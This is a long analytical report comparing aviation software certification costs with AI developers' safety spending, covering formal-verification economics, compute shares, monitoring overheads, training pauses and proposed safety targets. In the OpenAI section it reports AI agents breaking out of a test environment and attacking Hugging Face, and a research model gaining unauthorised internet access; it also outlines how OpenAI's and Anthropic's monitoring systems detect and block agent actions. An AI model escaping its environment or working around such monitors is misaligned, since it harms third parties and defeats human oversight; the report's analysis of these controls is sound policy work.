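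Dassault, which makes business jets, has the closest thing to a measured saving. Its engineers used to spend about a month on each release of the flight-control software arguing by hand that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred stated conditions. According to Moy and Ledinot, an expert needs about a month to set up tools that do this analysis, so there is no saving on the first release and a saving of roughly a person-month on each later one. Airbus also found that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mostly because it made maintenance easier, but gave no figure. An assurance share calculated for a first release would not include either saving.

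Even a large saving can leave verification's share of the total cost almost unchanged. Suppose Airbus spends 70 units on verification, including 30 on unit verification, and 30 units on building the software, including 15 on design. Only the 70% share for verification comes from Airbus; the other figures are illustrative. Halving the cost of design and unit verification would cut the total from 100 units to 77.5, but verification would still account for 71% of it.

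Surveys of the field make broader claims with weaker evidence. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of formal verification is hard to measure, because a bug fixed before release has hardly any measurable consequence. One success they cite is a mathematically verified compiler that improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%, which is a performance gain rather than a saving in assurance costs. Dantas and colleagues count more than £9.3 million of public research funding as part of their tool's economic impact, but that money was spent on the tool and doesn't show how much the tool saved.

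### The 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on enormous numbers of semi-random inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that such proofs used to take years of expert effort.

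The team turned these existing tests, which can only sample a program's inputs, into statements to prove for every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 points at which a test feeds data into a library. They show that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of a proof checker called Rocq confirmed them.

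The proofs apply to a model of one RISC-V processor running a single-threaded program, with a fixed amount of memory and a description of how Linux behaves. The model does not cover problems caused by threading, dynamic linking or faulty hardware, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The property is also narrower than the one proved for seL4, because a library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer. In separate work that OpenNET describes, Claude also proved what programs compute, showing that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to the published specification and that a new interpreter for part of the Python language follows a formal account of Python's behaviour. The team then ran 1.7 million random programs on the new interpreter and the standard one, and 99.95% of the results matched,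 with known edge cases accounting for the rest.

During the work, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Daniels found no such figures for the activities that aviation requires.

The labour involved is harder to estimate. EconoTimes reports that the project took a few weeks of elapsed time, and Anthropic's post names 15 people. If all 15 had worked on it full time for six weeks, the labour would come to about 1.7 person-years, compared with 20 for the seL4 proof. That figure leaves out any earlier work on tools, and the seL4 proof established a stronger property.

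The other part of the bill is computing. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title. At 10 to 20 tokens a line (a token is a word or part of one), that is 1.8 to 3.6 billion tokens. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists that model's price as $20 per million tokens of output, so writing the finished text once would cost $36,000 to $72,000. Failed attempts and the text the model had to read could multiply this many times. If the total were a hundred times higher, it would be $29,000 to $59,000 per library, still far below the $3.1 million spent on seL4. This estimate is very rough, and even the length of the proofs is disputed. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. A proper cost per proof would also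 include the money spent on targets that Claude failed to prove, whose specifications Anthropic is publishing.

Other groups are working on the same problem for more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof of how a complete Linux program behaves on the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. That project still needs experts to guide its AI models, and such experts are scarce.

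Those people increasingly work on deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the model of the system. In their example, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude a couple of short prompts and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs in a software kit. They accept that the bugs were real but say such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Their employer sells verification services, so it has an interest in this view. But the view fits Rushby's finding in aviation that the code usually did what its requirements said and the requirements were wrong. So far, AI has cut the cost of checking code against its specification, which was already the most reliable part of assurance.

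### Would a regulator accept the evidence?

An authority can accept an AI's proof without trusting the AI. Kleppmann explains that the proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the AI has to try again, and that the checker is a small program people can verify. The authority still has to trust the checker, the formal statement being proved and the model of the machine.

Aviation has accepted a new kind of proof before. When Airbus began using unit proof, DO-178B still called for tests, so the company had to persuade the authorities to allow proof instead. Moy and Ledinot report that DO-178C, issued in late 2011, and its supplement DO-333 fully support the method. The standard lagged industrial practice by nine years, but companies can now seek approval for AI-written proofs by the same route.

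Under DO-333, engineers who have a proof must still justify every assumption it relies on, such as the range of values a sensor can send. They must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and review the code for parts that no requirement calls for. They must also show that the proof tools are reliable, which at Airbus meant repeating the qualification tests for each new combination of settings and machine. An AI could draft much of this work, but a proof checker would not catch its mistakes.

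AI-written tests and reviews have the same weakness, and they make it harder to judge the independence that level A requires. If one copy of a model writes the code and another reviews it, they are likely to share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's program versions did.

AI is easiest to use where a tool checks its output. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe language models that propose loop invariants, which Airbus engineers wrote by hand for 336 functions. A wrong invariant does no harm because the proof fails. They also list compliance with safety standards among the problems still to solve.

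### What carries forward

The share of costs that past projects spent on assurance is still valid only if building and checking have become cheaper at the same rate, and neither rate is known for a certified project. If either cost has fallen by up to 80%, an old share of 50% could now be anywhere from 17% to 83% for the same evidence. A developer who wants to match aviation's care would do better to list the evidence the standard requires, such as requirements-based tests, independent reviews and justified assumptions, and price that list at current costs. For an AI developer, cheaper proofs will lower the price mainly for the conventional software around a model, because a proof about code doesn't prove how the model will behave.

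## What do AI developers spend on safety today?

The few published figures on what AI developers spend on safety cover only part of that spending. Anthropic classified about 6% of its research computing as safety work in one week of July 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. These percentages are measured against different totals, so the larger one doesn't show that OpenAI spends more. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of staff counts, publication counts, and the weeks of training that companies have given up.

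### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic classified about 6% of the R&D compute it used between 13 and 20 July as safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026.

Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because the safety total leaves out two kinds of spending. The first is work that improves both capabilities and safety, which counts as capabilities spending. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also easier to sell. The second is the compute used to run safety classifiers, which are filters that detect misuse.

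Either omission could be large. Suppose that of every 100 units of R&D compute, 6 go to pure safety research and 10 to mixed work. Counting half of the mixed work as safety would raise the share from 6% to 11%. Suppose instead that classifiers use another 4 units, outside the R&D total. Adding those units to both the safety compute and the total would give 10 out of 104, or just under 10%. The figures for mixed work and classifiers are invented, because the real ones aren't public.

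Counting mixed work as capabilities makes sense for limiting the compute used to make AI more capable, but it makes spending on safety look lower than it is. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) looks for a definition that governments or companies could use to set such a limit. A company under the limit would be tempted to relabel capabilities work as safety, so Westover and Sheffield would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work.

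A week is also a short period to measure, because safety's share can change when other work does. If safety research uses 6 units of compute every week and everything else uses 94, safety's share is 6%. If a large training run then ends and everything else drops to 54 units, the share rises to 10%, even though safety research still uses 6 units.

Anthropic's other caution is that compute doesn't measure effort, because safety research usually needs much less of it than training a frontier model does. Let *h* be the fraction of researchers who work on safety, and let each of them use *r* times as much compute as a colleague working on something else. Then

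safety's share of compute = *hr* / (*hr* + 1 − *h*).

If a quarter of a company's researchers work on safety and each uses a fifth as much compute as a researcher on other work, safety's share of compute is 6.25%. A company with 6% of its researchers on safety, each using as much compute as everyone else, would report almost the same figure.

Press reports disagree about another number in the disclosure. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12% of the compute used in AI-driven R&D, which would be twice its share of all R&D compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports instead that AI-driven R&D took about 12% of all R&D compute, which would not be a measure of safety spending. Both put safety's share of all R&D compute at 6%, so that figure is safer to quote.

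Compute has an advantage over other measures because it is easier to verify. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can count processors and the hours they run, but it is harder to check whether a given hour served safety, and Anthropic currently makes that classification itself. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data so they can monitor this and its other measurements.

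### OpenAI's 20% overhead

OpenAI built its new monitoring system after two events in the summer of 2026. Its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system with several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger and more expensive automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

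OpenAI estimates that this costs "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting it. The 20% is therefore an overhead on certain work, like certification overhead, and not a share of a budget. To turn it into a share of all compute, one also has to know how much of the company's compute the monitoring covers. If monitored inference makes up a fraction *m* of compute before monitoring begins, then

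monitoring's share of the new total = 0.2*m* / (1 + 0.2*m*).

| Monitored inference, as a share of compute before monitoring | Monitoring's share of the new total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

OpenAI hasn't published *m*, but it must be well below 100%. In August the company required monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations only when they involved tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, involves no inference of this kind. The 20% is an average, since OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between workloads.

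eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives the ratio correctly and then describes it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. That would be wrong even if OpenAI monitored everything, because a fifth added on top is a sixth of the new total. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, is more careful and applies the figure only to what the system covers. She also reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for it.

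The overhead leaves out most of what the company does for safety. It excludes alignment research, the staff who answer the alerts, and the engineering needed to isolate research computers from the internet, which OpenAI says came at "great cost".

Anthropic has published what its monitors do but not what they cost. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 one system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. These numbers suggest that nearly all of this checking is automated and that its cost is mostly compute.

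### The superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to superalignment, its name for the problem of how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. That share sounds much larger than Anthropic's. OpenAI set up a team to work on the problem, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was then the company's chief scientist.

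The words "to date" mean that the 20% refers to OpenAI's compute as of July 2023, and the company's total compute kept growing. If it tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 compute would have been 6.7% of the total by July 2024, 2.2% by July 2025 and 0.7% by July 2026. Under that assumption, by July 2025 OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while giving this work a much smaller share of its compute than the 6% Anthropic reported. The 20% could also be read as a total to spread over four years, which is a weaker promise. Spread evenly, it would be 5% of the 2023 compute at any one time.

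By most accounts the team never received what OpenAI had promised. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same month, Fortune magazine cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that its compute had never come close to the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. The same people said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%.

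Most of this testimony is anonymous, and some of it may come from people who left unhappy. But Leike's on-the-record complaint is consistent with it, and OpenAI has published no accounts that would show whether it is true. Even with full accounts, an auditor would have had to guess which of the possible promises to check.

### Staff and publications

Headcount should be a better measure of effort than the number of processors. The best-known headcount for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) and that departures had left about 16. These figures are one person's estimate for one kind of safety work, and they are too old to show much about OpenAI's staff in late 2026.

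A current count of safety staff would still depend on who is included. OpenAI names monitoring, alignment and security as its three safeguards, so counting only alignment researchers would leave out others who contribute to safety, such as an engineer who keeps a model's test environment off the internet. But counting the whole security department would include people who protect payroll data.

Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of effort as AI does more of the research. IT之家 reports that by August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. Ten safety researchers who direct hundreds of agents may do more work than fifty who don't, but a headcount leaves out the agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies track both how researchers spend their time and how much of the R&D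 budget goes on capital rather than labour. If companies split both records between safety and capabilities, the two together would measure effort much better than either a headcount or a share of compute.

Publications are easier to count because they are public. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and Finke rounded it to yes or no. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic, nearly the opposite of what the companies' reputations would suggest.

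The samples are too small to support strong conclusions. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post can change a year's share by 17 percentage points. For Anthropic, with about 17 posts a year, one post can change the share by six points. Each post also counts the same, whether it took a week or a year to produce.

The count also has errors in both directions. Readers of Finke's cross-posted version pointed out that it missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment blog, so the decline may partly reflect where the company publishes. Another commenter noted that the companies keep most of their research on language-model capabilities secret, which makes safety look like a larger part of their research than it is. A company could therefore raise its score by publishing less about capabilities. DeepMind's many natural-science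 papers, which have little to do with frontier models, make safety look like a smaller part than it is. Finke accepts the main faults and describes the result as an accurate measurement of something only doubtfully connected to the question.

### Delay as spending

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training to fix safety problems. The share of compute a developer uses for safety and the number of safety staff it employs don't include the time lost this way.

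| Developer | Length | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | To secure research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI, from August | Open-ended when announced | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | To gather more evidence of alignment first |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
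| Anthropic, announced 30 November | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | To improve security and alignment |

OpenAI described the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the six-week postponement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and said no incident had prompted it.

The table leaves out more gradual delays. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had also talked about slowing testing while they upgraded security. Fortune (2026) reports that the early evidence about Astra led to further internal restrictions. On 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment work first.

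The six-week postponement costs Anthropic the income it would have earned by launching its next model earlier. Its smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so most of its staff and processors are presumably still doing useful work, and six weeks of the R&D budget (11.5% of the year's total) should not be counted as safety spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, launching it six weeks late would cost about $780 million. The 10% is only an assumption, and the loss could be much larger if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

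*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. A small effect is plausible because research continues at Anthropic and other developers don't have to wait. But the estimate covers only the time gained, and the public could benefit much more if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious security flaw.

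Safety's share of compute rises when a developer pauses capabilities training or finishes a large run, even if it does no additional safety work. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if developers agreed to slow down together.

Companies' statements about their willingness to wait have been a poor guide to what they do. Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down in August. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic played down its readiness to bear real costs for safety in its October S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, and made any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. About a month later, Anthropic postponed its training run without an industry-wide agreement.

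### Developers that disclose nothing comparable

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceXAI and Mistral have published no figure for safety's share of their compute, staff or spending, and neither have the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. OpenAI has published an overhead but no share. These companies may still spend on safety, and DeepMind's index of papers shows that it does safety research. Anthropic's 6% is the only current share of its kind, so there is no way to tell whether it is high or low for the industry.

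Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and says that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log the processor-hours of every workload and publish the totals by category. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be as large as all the compute Anthropic counted as safety.

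## What would certification-level shares mean in an AI developer's budget?

A developer that puts 6% of its R&D compute into safety would need nearly six times as much safety compute to reach one third, and 8.5 times as much to reach one half, if its total R&D compute stayed the same. Both shares fall within the range the evidence supports for critical aircraft software. Several writers have proposed targets of similar size for AI, but none based theirs on certified software, and only one used a figure from another safety-critical industry.

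### Targets set by judgement

The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

Bengio and his co-authors don't show how they arrived at a third, and describe it only as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". A third would match capabilities funding only if another third went to something else, such as product work. They argue for spending more because safety accounts for an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications, and because training bigger models won't solve problems such as unpredictable behaviour in new situations. These points support a large increase but not any particular fraction. The target is also broad enough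 that a company could count research on bias, or on defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, as well as alignment research and evaluations.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) includes a much more drastic option. Developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, so safety would take at least 83% of R&D compute (25 of 30 percentage points). The two minimums are examples, and the paper gives no derivation for them.

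Under this option, companies would have to publish the results of the safety work and nearly all of its code. A company that used the compute for capabilities research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so regulators would not have to judge which projects were really about safety. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would rise once the rules were working. The starting figure therefore depends on how much cheating regulators could tolerate rather than on how much safety research is needed.

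Another option in the same proposal limits risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. The AI Futures Project itself calls this "enormously high" compared with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Spread over the 730 hours in a month, the 1% limit is about 14,000 times aviation's hourly limit.

In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a limit on capabilities research rather than a minimum for safety. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They expect that even this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. Because the cap is meant to gain time, it is of little use for deciding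 how much safety work a developer should do.

### The nuclear comparison

The pseudonymous ptd (2026) takes the 25% in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* from nuclear power. According to ptd, nuclear plants often put 20% to 30% of their capital costs into safety "at the lower bound", and 25% is the midpoint. The ECI in the title is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for how capable a model is.

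ptd arrives at 205 points by comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points. Chernobyl did 117 to 233 times as much damage as the hack, which is 6.9 to 7.9 doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Adding those to 169 gives 203 to 208.

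The threshold works like a criticality level, but ptd acknowledges that the calculation is fragile. If danger doubled every ten points instead of every five, the same reasoning would give a threshold of 238 to 248.

The nuclear percentage has weak support too. ptd cites a record in the US Department of Energy's database of technical reports and Hitachi's answer in a survey of vendors for a European small-reactor programme. One vendor's answer cannot establish what plants "often" spend. If 20% to 30% is a lower bound, its midpoint is not a typical share. The figure remains ptd's claim until someone traces it to the accounts of actual plants.

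Those accounts might not settle it either. An article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains that safety measures raise a plant's cost directly, through extra equipment, and indirectly, through more engineering work, longer construction and larger contingency funds. Suppose that $15 of every $100 goes on safety equipment, $5 on the extra engineering and $5 on the resulting delay. Safety then takes 15% of the capital cost if only the equipment is counted, or 25% if the indirect costs are included. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, also finds it difficult to separate the effect of regulation from those of management and design. In the worst cases in the 1970s and 1980s, the rules changed during construction and builders had to redo finished work.

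ptd also applies the 25% share of capital cost to all compute, including the compute that serves customers. Capital cost covers building a plant, not running it, so its nearest equivalent in AI is the cost of developing a model. For a company that uses 68% of its compute for R&D, 25% of all compute is 37% of R&D compute.

### Gan's economic model

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks how a developer should divide its compute among capability research, safety research and customers to minimize the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and Gan assumes the developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers.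 Safety's share of R&D is therefore 9%, somewhat above the 6% that Anthropic reported.

The danger at any moment is a hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

State risk is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month. Step risk is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both. The total hazard over the whole period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), one of Gan's companion papers, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

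More safety compute builds knowledge faster, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the 5% share would happen without any dedicated compute, for instance from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share *s*, so

learning speed = ½ + ½√(*s* / 5%).

Tripling the share from 5% to 15% makes learning only 37% faster. Raising it tenfold, to half of all compute, roughly doubles the speed.

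The risk figures come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". They give a full-speed takeoff a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation based on safety cases could cut to about 40%. Gan uses the 40% figure to derive how effective safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another companion paper, explains that the model treats the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute stands still and safety research continues. For the pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, or about 64% over the year.

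With these inputs, extra safety compute taken from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. *H* falls by about half in both cases. The developer gets these results only by using more of the safety compute early, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger.

However, the amount that goes to safety is determined by a limit on customers' losses, not by the hazards. Gan sets this limit, as a policy choice, at 11.5% of the value of the services customers would have received during the period. That value depends on the square root of customers' compute, so losing 11.5% of it leaves them with 0.885², or 78%, of the compute. Their share falls from 45% to about 35%, and the ten points go to safety. If the safety share has to stay constant, this limit allows just under 15%, whether the chance of catastrophe starts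 at 75% or 25%. A limit of 25.5% would allow a safety share of 25%, or a third of R&D.

The fall to 51% is therefore what the AI Futures Project's guesses would imply, and Gan describes it that way too. The most important guess is the effect of the pause. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of a whole regulatory system, which could also stop a developer from using a model caught misbehaving. Gan credits the entire improvement to time spent on safety research, and notes that this choice makes such research productive in the calculation. If the research were less productive than Gan assumes, the same compute would reduce risk by less.

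Gan's model is more useful for deciding where the compute should come from. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but delays the better models and extra compute that customers would eventually get. In the baseline, taking it from customers sacrifices less. The reverse is true when capability research uses more than about 64% of compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending goes on something other than paying customers. Based on those accounts, a developer like Anthropic should take the extra safety compute from capability research as well.

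### Converting the shares into compute

The cap relies on the public compute accounts that Dean and Larsen propose. A company would convert its compute on different chips into a common unit and might publish the totals every two weeks. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities work, and an outside auditor would check the accounts. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly any restriction on AI research needs accounts like these, because a company could otherwise move forbidden work to computers that nobody monitors.

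Dean and Larsen illustrate the accounts with made-up percentages, before and after a company moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

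Before the change, non-capabilities R&D is 4 of the 68 points spent on R&D, or 6%, which happens to match Anthropic's reported share. If the classifiers also count as safety, the share is 8 of 72 points, or 11%.

After the change, the R&D share is 11 out of 30, or 37%, which is above Bengio's target. With classifiers it is 22 out of 41, or 54%. Yet the compute for non-capabilities R&D has less than tripled, and most of the rise in the share comes from the 70% cut in capabilities R&D. A developer can therefore reach a given share by very different routes:

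| Safety's share of R&D | Total R&D stays at 68: safety needs | Capabilities stay at 64: safety needs | Safety stays at 4: capabilities fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 21 | 12 |
| One third | 23 | 32 | 8 |
| One half | 34 | 64 | 4 |
| Three quarters | 51 | 192 | 1.3 |

If total R&D stays fixed, raising safety's share to one third takes 5.7 times the present 4 points and cuts capabilities research by 29%. Raising it to one half takes 8.5 times the present amount and cuts capabilities research by 47%. The increases are smaller if classifiers count as safety, because the company then starts with 8 points out of 72. Reaching one third would take three times that amount, and reaching one half would take 4.5 times.

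Certification overhead is closer to the third column, because an aircraft maker adds assurance on top of the cost of building the software. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could not keep adding safety work this way for long. If it kept capabilities research at 64 points, raising safety to a third would use every chip that now serves customers or stands idle, and raising it to a half would take more chips than the company has.

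The change is much easier when a developer's compute is growing. Gan reports that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. If R&D compute doubles from 68 units to 136, a developer could give half of it to safety and still have 68 units for capabilities, slightly more than the 64 it had before. Capabilities research would grow more slowly than it otherwise would have. But safety compute would have to grow 17-fold in six months, from 4 units to 68, and the developer would need enough useful safety projects to use it.

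In the fourth column, a company reaches one third just by cutting capabilities research to 8 points. That would slow the development of dangerous models, as Dean and Larsen want, but it wouldn't add any evidence that existing models are safe. A company could also raise its share by relabelling other work. Westover and Sheffield's proposed definition of non-capabilities work can include some narrow product development, so a company could raise its 4% by building features unrelated to safety.

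The proposals look different once they all divide safety by R&D:

| Proposal | Target as stated | Safety as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Gan, constant share | Just under 15% of compute, with 50% for capabilities | 23% |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of the R&D budget | 33% or more |
| ptd | 25% of compute | 37%, if R&D stays at 68% of compute |
| Dean and Larsen, example after reallocation | 11% of compute, with 19% for capabilities | 37% |
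| AI Futures Project, August minimums | 25% of compute, with 5% left for capabilities | 83% |

### Converting the shares into money

The research group Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI developers. The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published when they went public in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its own "optimistic" projections for 2025, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. Anthropic's staff figure includes other expenses, so its staff amounts below are upper limits.

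| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | up to 2,900 | 48 | 72 |
| One third of R&D compute | 1,367 | 47 | 61 |
| One third of staff costs | up to 967 | 16 | 24 |
| One third of both | up to 2,333 | 63 | 85 |

If Anthropic's 6% safety share for one week in July 2026 had also applied throughout 2025, safety would have used about $250 million of that year's R&D compute. A one-third share would have been about $1.4 billion, and a one-half share about $2.05 billion. Anthropic could have reached either share without spending more by moving existing compute to safety, but adding safety compute without cutting capabilities research would have cost another $1.7 billion to reach one third or $3.6 billion to reach one half.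 Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.5 billion, and it was already spending $5.2 billion more than it earned.

These amounts are out of date. If Anthropic's R&D compute has also doubled every six months, the 2026 bill is about four times as large, and a third of it would be roughly $5.5 billion. But the company can afford much more, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025.

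The target is much cheaper if it applies to staff costs instead. For MiniMax, a third of staff costs is $16 million, compared with $47 million for a third of R&D compute. Staff costs are also more comparable to most of the aviation figures, which mainly count working hours. However, Epoch AI's staff figures seem to cover all employees, including sales and administration, so a third of research salaries would be less than $16 million.

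Applying the target to researchers would produce a very different company from applying it to compute. If each safety researcher uses a fifth as much compute as a colleague working on capabilities, a company with a third of its researchers on safety uses only 9% of its R&D compute for safety. At MiniMax, if all staff were researchers on equal pay, safety staff and compute would together cost about $29 million, or 15% of total spending on staff and R&D compute. To use a third of its compute for safety with the same compute per researcher, a company would have to put 71% of its researchers on safety, and to use half it would need 83%. It could also reach a third by keeping a third of its researchers on safety and giving each of them five times as much compute.

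## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

AI is most like certified software in that no one can establish the safety of either just by watching it work. An airliner's software and a frontier AI model can each behave well for a very long time and then fail disastrously. Aviation therefore pays for indirect evidence of safety, and AI developers have the same reason to want more than a good record in use.

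Both fields also work under commercial pressure. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations and have to keep improving their models to justify them. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. Boeing faced a milder form of this pressure when its staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification and pilot training.

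Industries that must certify their software have survived high assurance costs. Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, kept selling avionics after it began spending more on certification than on product development. Airbus sells airliners even though its engineers estimate that verification accounts for about 70% of software development cost.

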